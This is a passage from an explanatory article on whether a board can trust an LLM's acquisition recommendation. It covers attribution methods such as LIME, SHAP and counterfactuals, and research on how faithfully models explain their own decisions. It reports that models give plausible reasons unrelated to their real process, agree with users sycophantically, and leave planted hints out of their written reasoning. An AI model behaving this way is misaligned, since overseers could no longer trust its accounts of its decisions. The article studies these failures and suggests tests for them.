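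Whether an LLM's recommendation can be traced depends on the question. An analyst who has the model and the original documents can find out which of the 400 contracts were necessary by removing each in turn, which takes 400 runs, or a few times that if the answers vary. Testing every combination of contracts for sufficiency is impossible because it would take 2⁴⁰⁰ runs. Rerunning the model on new inputs, however often, doesn't reveal its internal process.

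The lack of a unique answer differs from the other obstacles because better tools and full disclosure by the developer would not remove it. We know everything about the one-line rule, and it still has two smallest sufficient sets of factors. The board can ask for both sets or specify a contrast, but it can't expect further research to show which set was the real reason.

An explanation can become too long to be useful as the number of factors grows. Suppose that a rule recommends any target for which at least 10 of 20 favourable statements are true, and that all 20 are true of the sensor firm. No single statement is necessary, and any 10 are sufficient, so there are 184,756 smallest sufficient sets. Each set can also be too large to take in, a general criticism that *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges. In its case studies, ruling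 out impossible combinations of facts shortened some of the reasons but increased their number. All 184,756 sets in the invented example can be summarised as "at least 10 of the 20 are true" because someone wrote the rule that way, but nobody writes such a rule for a deep network.

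## How well do scores for each factor explain a recommendation?

Attribution methods try to measure how much each factor contributed to a recommendation. They give every factor a score, which is positive if the factor pushed the model towards "buy" and negative if it pushed the other way. The board of the pump manufacturer might receive a bar chart with a long bar for growth, a shorter one for the low price, and a small negative one for dependence on one customer. The chart looks a lot like a scorecard, although a deep network doesn't contain one. How far the board can rely on the chart depends on how the analyst computed the scores.

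### How the methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the model with a small linear model that holds only near one input. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces removed, and runs the model on all of them. It then chooses the linear model *g* that makes this sum as small as possible while using only a few factors:

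Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *f(z)* is the real model's output for copy *z*, and the weight *π(z)* is larger for copies that resemble the original. The weights inside *g* are the scores. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so a customer could use it on Jev without seeing any parameters. If an LLM returns only text, the analyst has to run the model on each copy several times to estimate the probability of "buy".

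The one-line rule recommends buying if there is no lawsuit and either growth is high or the price is low. Suppose that removing a factor means replacing it with its unfavourable value, so that the three factors allow eight copies of the input. If LIME counted all eight equally, it would score high growth at 0.25, the low price at 0.25 and the absence of a lawsuit at 0.75, starting from −0.25. These numbers add up to 1 for the sensor firm, which is correct. For a firm whose only advantage is having no lawsuit, they add up to 0.5, although the rule rejects that firm. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the real one is highly nonlinear near the input, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

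Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model with *n* factors, the score of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors. *v(S)* is the model's output when the factors in *S* keep their actual values and the rest take the values of a comparison case, called the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in *S* come before factor *i*.

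The baseline is a slow-growing, expensive firm with a pending lawsuit, and "buy" counts as 1 and "do not buy" as 0. An analyst can turn this firm into the sensor firm by changing one factor at a time, in six possible orders. Removing the lawsuit produces "buy" in four of them. High growth and the low price each produce it in only one, when that change comes second, right after the lawsuit is removed. The scores are therefore 1/6 for growth, 1/6 for price and 2/3 for the absence of a lawsuit.

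The popular tool SHAP estimates Shapley values, usually by averaging over many baseline cases, and it also needs only the model's inputs and outputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that LIME's calculation yields Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way. The paper also proved that, among methods that add up one score per factor, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing factor gets zero, and a factor's score never falls when its contribution grows. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it does not settle which baseline to use.

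Integrated gradients require more access. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly, and computing it normally requires the model's parameters. An analyst could do this with Kimi K3, but a customer of Jev could not. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, although *x* caused the whole rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input *x*:

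IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These scores also add up to the difference between the two outputs, and 20 to 300 runs are enough to estimate them. But they can differ from Shapley values. Suppose a model values a firm at its production capacity or the demand for its products, whichever is smaller, because the firm can't sell more than either allows. If capacity is 1, demand is 3 and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give capacity all the credit, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

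A counterfactual explanation has no scores. It describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if the sensor firm had faced a lawsuit, the model would have rejected it". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds such changes by searching for an input *x′* that brings the output close to a chosen target *y′* while staying near the original:

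λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The search minimises this sum and raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. The distance *d* adds up the changes to all factors, each divided by how much that factor typically varies. This favours changing only a few factors. Gradients make the search faster, but anyone who can run the model can check the result.

The counterfactual about the lawsuit is correct, but it leaves out growth and price, even though the rule would have rejected the firm without at least one of them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* warns against concluding that a factor was irrelevant just because the counterfactual left it unchanged. With deep networks, the nearest input that changes the answer may also differ from the original in many tiny ways that no real company would show.

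### The same recommendation with different scores

The Shapley scores for the sensor firm change with the baseline, even though the rule and the firm stay the same:

| Baseline | High growth | Low price | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, expensive firm with a lawsuit | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Fast-growing, expensive firm with a lawsuit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all eight kinds of firm, equally common | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
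| The same average, but only 10% of firms face a lawsuit | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

In the second row, growth scores zero because the baseline firm also has high growth, so growth can't explain any difference between the two firms. Price also scores zero, because high growth has already met the condition that a low price would meet. In the last row, the absence of a lawsuit ranks below growth and price, although it is the only factor whose change alone would reverse the recommendation. It ranks low because most firms in that comparison have no lawsuit, so this factor barely distinguishes the sensor firm from them.

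All four rows are correct answers to different questions. A director who asks why the model preferred the sensor firm to a particular rival should get scores with that rival as the baseline. If the chart doesn't name a baseline, the director can't tell which question the scores answer.

Averaging over baselines can also hide a decisive factor. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example that can be put in business terms. Suppose a model predicts a return of 1 for any target with long-term contracts. For targets without them, it predicts 1.5 if the patents are strong and −0.5 if they are weak. If a target has both long-term contracts and strong patents, the contracts alone guarantee the prediction of 1. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, SHAP scores the contracts at 0 and the patents at 0.25. The contracts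 score 0 because adding them to the average target raises the prediction by 0.25, adding them to the average target with strong patents lowers it by 0.25, and the two effects cancel.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but setting *v(S)* to 1 if the factors in *S* guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. For the one-line rule, this gives scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 without having to choose a baseline. But the guarantee is hard to check. For complex models, their tool tests it only on a sample of cases, so an untested case could break it. Across 11 data sets, the average overlap between the tool's rankings and SHAP's ranged from 0 for images of digits to 0.84 for a small set of flower measurements, where 1 means identical rankings.

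### What nobody can infer from a score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score for growth does not reliably show that more growth would move the model towards recommending a purchase, although a director will probably assume it does. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model only adds up separate functions of each factor, each factor's score depends only on its own function.

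The theorem assumes that the factor can vary around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The proof covers continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values.

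Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as "more growth raises the output" and "more growth lowers it", using only the scores. Let sensitivity be the test's guaranteed rate of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity its guaranteed rate of correctly ruling it out when the first is present. Then for any such test

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 50% for each.

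Two networks can give a factor the same score but respond differently when that factor changes. For example, suppose two networks judge firms only by growth, and the baseline is a firm with no growth. Both output 0.5 for the baseline and 0.8 for the sensor firm, which grew 14%, so completeness requires a growth score of 0.3 for both. The first network's output keeps rising beyond 14%. The second's peaks at 10% and is falling by 14%, perhaps because very fast growth was often followed by trouble in its training data. A little more growth would therefore raise the firm's output from the first network and lower it from the second.

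The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models in a class, so scores could still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. They asked whether raising a factor would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The networks were small, and the experiments predate the models that companies now consult. The proof still applies to newer models, because it depends on how rich a class of models is, and larger networks are, if anything, richer than it requires.

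### When methods disagree

Running several methods may not settle the matter, because they often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on four data sets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank on both lists. The team also showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved them. In 86% of the responses, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

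That news classifier is an old design, but the same problem occurs with LLMs. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of integrated gradients to rank the same sets of explanations for 10,880 examples. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. LIME's score of 0.75 and the Shapley value of 0.67 for the absence of a lawsuit use the same baseline, and both are correct. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate before acting. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a baseline, because a badly chosen baseline will distort all their scores.

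Even a single method can give unstable results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a prediction model fixed and replaced exact values of one factor with ranges, much as an analyst might enter "10–20%" instead of 14%. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but in some conditions SHAP scores changed substantially for up to 94% of cases whose class stayed the same. Retraining the model can also reverse the ranking of two correlated factors, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility*.

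A convincing picture doesn't prove that a method works, either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and checked whether the highlighting changed. They also checked whether it changed when a network was trained on randomly shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same pictures after the parameters became random, so those pictures could not be explaining what the network had learned. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, because the pictures still looked similar but the signs of the scores changed.

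*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. So a failure on one task doesn't show that a method is unreliable on every task. The original tests still expose a risk for boards. A display that highlights "terminate" and "change of control" in a contract looks sensible to a lawyer, but those words might be highlighted whatever the model had learned.

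### What the scores are good for

Scores are useful for finding suspicious behaviour that a person can then test directly. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on new examples. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

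This success doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because nobody had to trust the exact score. Once LIME highlighted "Posting", anyone could check the training data or delete the word and run the classifier again. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. If the seller's brochure got a high score in the sensor-firm case, the analyst could rewrite it in neutral language and check whether the model still recommended buying.

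Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with the precise question and querying the model directly. Their guarantee can require many runs. They need about 20,000 to detect whether a 5% change in ten factors moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, even after assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. A board's question is often narrower, such as whether the model would still output "buy" without the change-of-control clause. Answering that takes one edited contract and enough runs to average out any randomness in the answers.

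### SHAP on bankruptcies and loans

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to four open LLMs with 3 to 9 billion parameters and compared the scores with the models' own explanations of which factors mattered. The models estimated the probability that a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, that a borrower would repay a loan, and that a finance worker in Hong Kong would lose a licence.

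For each task, the researchers computed SHAP scores for 250 cases. They classed a factor's effect as positive if higher values of the factor went with higher scores, negative if higher values went with lower scores, and neutral if there was little relation. Separately, they gave the LLM each factor's name and asked which of the three effects the factor would have. Guessing would match SHAP about 33% of the time.

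Averaged over the three tasks, agreement ranged from 25.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57.2% for Gemma-2-9B. It ranged from 3 to 13 of 20 factors on bankruptcies and from 3 to 8 of 12 on loans. Asking the models to give a reason with each answer raised all four models' averages, by between 1.6 and 8.3 percentage points.

These results show that a model's description of a factor and its SHAP score often conflict, but not which is wrong. SHAP scores depend on the baseline here too, and AlMarri and colleagues used only five typical cases as theirs. They also asked the LLMs about each factor in general, so the models may have described how debt or profit should affect bankruptcy rather than how they had used it in these cases. The models were small and far weaker than those now available, and some of their predictions were barely better than chance. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on current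 models before a board could apply the percentages to its own adviser.

### Why a data room is harder to score than a table

AlMarri and colleagues worked with tables of 12 to 20 named numerical factors. The documents in a data room aren't divided into factors, so the analyst has to choose whether to treat each contract, clause or word as one, and this choice affects the scores. Suppose ten passages mention that the largest customer may leave, and any one of them is enough to change the recommendation to "do not buy". If the analyst treats the ten passages as one factor, that factor gets all the credit for the change. If each passage is a separate factor, each gets a tenth of the credit, and would get even less if more passages mentioned the risk, so all ten may drop out of the chart. Removing any single passage would have no effect, because the other nine remain.

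Removing text is also harder than changing a number. An analyst can replace 14% growth in a table with another firm's figure, but deleting a clause from a contract may leave references to it elsewhere, and deleting random words produces text unlike anything a lawyer would write. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such inputs could distort Shapley scores, because the network may not have been trained on anything like them. Single words also make poor factors, because their meaning depends on the words around them.

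Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Calculating them exactly requires averaging over 2ᵖ sets of *p* factors, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. AlMarri and colleagues sampled only four orders of the factors and still needed about 440 runs to score one loan application with 21 factors. The same procedure would take 8,020 runs for 400 contracts, and the model would have to read most of a data room in many of those runs. Scoring two million words separately would take 40 million runs. Integrated gradients avoid this growth in the number of runs, but they require access to the model's parameters and would return millions of scores that someone has to combine into a readable explanation.

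A scoring network or decision model returns one number, which an attribution method can divide among the factors. An LLM's recommendation is harder to attribute because the model may write several pages of reasoning before "buy", and the probability of that word then depends on the reasoning as well as the documents. If the analyst removes a contract but keeps the reasoning fixed, the model's earlier conclusions about that contract remain in its input. If the model writes new reasoning each time, the recommendation may change because the reasoning varies by chance, and the analyst needs many more runs to separate that variation from the effect of the contract.

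## Can the model be trusted to say why it made the recommendation?

Asking an LLM for its reasons takes much less computation than calculating attribution scores. Scoring 400 contracts can take thousands of runs, but a director who types "why did you recommend buying?" gets a reply in seconds. The reasons given might be that the sensor firm is growing by 14% a year, its price is low and its products fit well with industrial pumps. Experiments suggest that such replies are often partly right, but an LLM can produce a convincing reply that has little to do with what led it to recommend buying.

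### The explanation is a second output

When the director asks why, the software adds the question to the documents and the memo, and the network generates a reply token by token. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the decision and the explanation as two functions:

Y = f_θ(X, U_Y)

Z = g_θ(X, Y, U_Z)

Here *X* is the input, *Y* the decision, *Z* the explanation and *θ* the model's parameters. Each *U* covers everything else that affects the result, such as tendencies from training and the random choice of tokens. The explanation depends on the decision, so the model can generate reasons to fit whatever decision it produced. If chance had produced "do not buy" instead, its explanation might have been that the firm depends too heavily on one customer.

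The second function does not require the model to draw on the process that produced *Y*. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that an LLM has no access to that process. This is probably too strong when the question is asked in the same conversation, because attention lets later tokens use numbers that the network stored while reading the documents and producing "buy". Some information about the decision is therefore still available. But training does little to make the model use it, because people who rate answers can tell whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but not whether it matches the calculation.

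Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking an LLM to explain its predictions can change their accuracy, so a memo with reasons may contain a different recommendation from a one-word answer. LLMs also tend to agree with their users, so a director who asks whether growth was the reason may get a yes whether or not it was. People often find an LLM's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

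A model can also give the correct reason by guessing, without any knowledge of how it reached its recommendation. Most buyers care about growth, so an analyst who had never seen the model could guess that growth mattered and would often be right. Such guesses fail when the model relies on something unusual, such as the confident tone of the seller's brochure, which is when a board most needs an accurate explanation.

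*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* tests explanations by changing one factor in the input. The new explanation should mention that factor if the decision changes and omit it if the decision stays the same. This is easy to check, but a reasonable explanation can fail the test. Under the one-line rule from earlier, a fast-growing, expensive firm with no lawsuit gets "buy", and still does if the seller cuts the price. An explanation that then mentions the low price fails, although a low price and no lawsuit are enough for "buy" on their own. It therefore helps to measure whether the cited factors are sufficient for the decision, as well as whether they are necessary.

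### What models cited when they matched clients with advisors

Pawar and colleagues measured both at BNY in September 2026. They gave each model descriptions of 13 financial advisors and 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 fields such as age, financial goals and investible assets. The model had to choose one advisor for each client and name, in order, the three fields that most influenced the choice. The researchers then compared these answers with the necessity and sufficiency scores described earlier.

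The instructions listed the exact names of the 18 fields and told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a field were different and whether that field alone would determine it. This roughly described what the researchers would measure, which gave the models a good chance of doing well.

Four of the study's eight models are the same model, GPT-5.4, run with different amounts of reasoning, so it contributes half of every average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

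The researchers used a rank correlation to compare a model's ranking with the measured one. With three fields and no ties, the correlation is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if two neighbouring fields are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average zero. The mean correlation was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency. For necessity, the models ranged from 0.153 (Haiku 4.5) to 0.571 (Sonnet 5).

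The models also left out important fields. In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited field was more necessary than the weakest of the three cited ones, and in 58.1% at least one was more sufficient. Changing the first field a model cited altered its choice of advisor 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the second, 48% for the third and 70% for the strongest uncited field. In the sensor-firm case, the equivalent would be a memo that cites growth, price and patents but omits a lawsuit that mattered almost as much as growth.

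These figures probably make the explanations look somewhat worse than they were. Each score comes from only three runs, and the researchers compared the weakest cited field with the strongest of 15 uncited ones, so chance variation makes finding an omission more likely. The models also did far better than random picks from the 816 possible sets of three fields out of 18.

The explanations were more accurate about the models' general behavior than about individual clients. Across all the profiles, the fields that a model's explanations cited most often were usually the ones that mattered most, with a correlation of 0.903 for necessity. A company that uses a model to screen hundreds of acquisitions could therefore learn a good deal from the reasons cited most often, but its board could rely less on the explanation for recommending one particular firm.

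More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 to choose which fields to cite, but did not consistently improve their order:

| Reasoning effort | Responses that omit a more sufficient field | Rank correlation with necessity | Rank correlation with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

Choosing the right fields and ranking them are separate abilities in other models too. Opus 4.6 omitted a more necessary field in 51% of its responses and Sonnet 5 in 64%, but Sonnet 5 put the fields it cited in a much better order.

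In a second task, the models rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages. The models did better on this task, with mean rank correlations of 0.431 for necessity and 0.580 for sufficiency. An uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one in 25.8% of comparisons for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. But each prompt had at most four factors, so a model that cited three could omit only one. The models most often cited attempts to trick an AI into ignoring its rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings. They may have cited what sounded most serious, and a board should expect the same when a memo lists the risks of a deal.

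Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests of this kind because an LLM may react to something as minor as a missing comma, and when information is removed, it may fall back on general knowledge or respond to the strangeness of the input. Pawar and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring necessity in two ways for two of the models, once by replacing a value with a different valid one and once by marking it as unknown. The two methods gave different scores, but both ranked the first cited field above the second and the second above the third.

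The same test would be harder to run on a memo, because an analyst would first have to turn its prose into a list of factors. When models could name factors in their own words, 93% of the positions in their lists changed when the researchers asked again, often because the wording was different. With fixed names, 24% still changed. Pawar and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a set of claims to test. If the memo says that the low price was decisive, the analyst can raise the price in the documents and run the model again.

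### Can models report preferences that nobody would guess?

The BNY results don't show whether a model's correct citations came from self-knowledge or from common sense about what clients want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, excluded common sense by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 decisions for different characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. In each decision, two options differed on five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher total:

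score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used those to calculate the weights each model was applying. In separate sessions, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

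The weights GPT-4o reported had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, and for GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.50. For the original versions of the two models, which had not learned the random preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because they made those choices in other sessions.

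Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights, using the correct answers for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports with a correlation of 0.54 account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and those with a correlation of 0.74 account for about 55%. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

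The training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled in the models. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain part of the accuracy in this test, because the weights were no longer random.

These results are good evidence that an LLM can describe something it has learned without having read a description of it, but they don't show that it does so by examining its own internal processes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves in a way that matches those choices. This matters if a company wants to rely on a model's reports about decisions unlike those in the experiment.

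The decisions were also unusually easy to describe, because each followed a scorecard with five weights. In the two-input network described earlier, selling in the buyer's market counts in a target's favor in some cases and against it in others, so no single weight would describe its effect correctly. A model could also report its usual weights accurately and still misstate how it reached a particular decision. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment shows what training can achieve, not how well today's commercial models explain acquisitions.

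### Do explanations help people predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the model says it recommended the sensor firm because of its growth, that explanation should help the observer predict the model's advice on a similar firm that is growing slowly.

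The researchers took records from seven data sets, including ones on employees who might quit, customers of a bank's marketing campaign and patients with possible heart disease. A model answered a yes-or-no question about a record and explained its answer. Five other LLMs then predicted its answer for another real record that differed in at most two fields, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

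NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, and the NSG is 33%.

Across 7,000 pairs of records, explanations from all 18 models tested made predictions more accurate. They corrected 11.0% to 36.5% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The models' written reasoning also helped when the researchers used it in place of the explanations. Larger models did better in Qwen 3, one of the open families, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

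An explanation could help simply by describing how any sensible model would think about the case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families:

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
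|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage it gives is small, though consistent. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, even though that model had no information about how the first one had reached its answer. If a board asked a second LLM to guess why the first had recommended buying the sensor firm, the guess might be almost as informative as the first model's own account.

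Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% were so misleading that all five observers predicted the wrong answer, with 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and around 7% for the strongest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

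A director who heard the first explanation would have taken it for a rule the model applies to everyone. Despite such cases, Mayne and colleagues found little sign overall that models hide their biases. In predictions of income, for example, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

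Part of the remaining error is due to chance, because no one can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would score only 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

A high average score doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is right. The results varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Each record had a few fields and the answers were yes or no, so the scores can't be applied to a memo based on 400 contracts. But an analyst could adapt the method by reading the memo, predicting what the model would recommend if the sensor firm's growth halved, and then running that case.

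### Training models to describe their own computations

Developers might get better explanations by training models to give them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open LLM, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end. For each question, they removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer.

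About half of the answers depended on the hint, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so its predictions nearly always implied that the hint did not matter. It got the whole prediction right, including the new answer, 8.9% of the time. After training, a copy of the model got 83.4% right. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, predicted Qwen's behaviour correctly 58.1% of the time, so the copy had an advantage in explaining Qwen.

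The researchers found the same pattern when they changed numbers inside the network rather than words in the input. The trained copy correctly predicted the effect 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the trained Llama model and 5.0% for the untrained Qwen.

These gains are much larger than better prompts have produced. Pawar and colleagues tried several techniques, including asking models to criticise and revise their explanations, and none helped consistently. But the training needs correct answers, which the researchers could generate by running the model once more without the hint. Nobody has such answers for acquisitions, where the relevant factor may be a combination of clauses in several contracts.

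The trained copy starts with the same parameters as the original model, but the original's parameters stay fixed, so the copy is a separate model that explains the original. A company would have to rely on the developer to provide an explainer for the exact model that gave the advice. Li and colleagues say that users should always check such explanations with experiments when the stakes are high, and warn that better explanations could make people trust a model too much.

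### True reasons that leave the answer unchanged

An explanation can be true and still mislead someone who acts on it. The one-line rule returns "do not buy" for a slow-growing, expensive firm with a pending lawsuit. An explanation that gives the lawsuit as the reason is correct. But if the seller settles the lawsuit and comes back, the rule returns "do not buy" again, because the firm's growth is still low and its price high.

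*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem with seven sets of written rules, including US rules on public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact was enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B, an open LLM, explained that the family's assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would still be denied because of the home.

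Such cases are common when several rules can each lead to a denial. In six of the seven systems, when a denial had two or more separate reasons, fixing any single one would not have reversed the decision at least 95% of the time. The study therefore tests whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision. For denials with several reasons, the five strongest commercial models passed between 92% and 99% of the time, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed between 23% and 70% of the time. With four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

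The usual checks on explanations missed the problem. Arunkumar V asked three LLMs to judge whether the reasons were correct, and they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 points out of 5. Their scores differed little between explanations that worked, meaning that acting on them would change the decision, and those that didn't. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would change the decision, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored a working explanation above a failing one about 97% of the time. Asking the original model to name every rule behind the denial also helped. All 14 open models with success rates below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

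The LLMs in this study explained decisions made by a separate set of rules, which they could usually read. The results therefore don't show whether an LLM describes its own decisions faithfully. They apply more directly to systems in which a decision model such as Jev makes the choice and an LLM writes the memo. The LLM can't read the rule there. Arunkumar V tested a version of this by withholding the rules from Gemma-4-31B, and its success rate fell from 97% to 58%.

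A board that asks a model why it rejected a firm may get one true reason but not the others. It is better to ask the model to list everything that would have to change before it would recommend buying, because that question calls for a complete answer. An analyst can then test the answer by making those changes in the input. The test is necessary because such advice often fails. When Arunkumar V asked three small models to say exactly what a person should change to get a request approved, following the advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

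### Reasoning written before the answer

Written reasoning has an advantage over an explanation that the model gives afterwards, because it can affect the answer. The model first writes its reasoning *r* from the input *x*, and then produces the answer *y* from both:

r ~ p(r | x)

y ~ p(y | x, r)

If the reasoning contains a valuation of the sensor firm, the word "buy" may depend on that valuation. An analyst who can edit the reasoning can test this by changing the valuation and seeing whether the answer changes. But the second line also contains *x*, so a fact in the documents can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The documents can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a confident brochure might lead the model to write an optimistic valuation.

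Researchers first demonstrated such omissions by planting hints. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A for the next question, but their written reasoning justified the choice in other ways and didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

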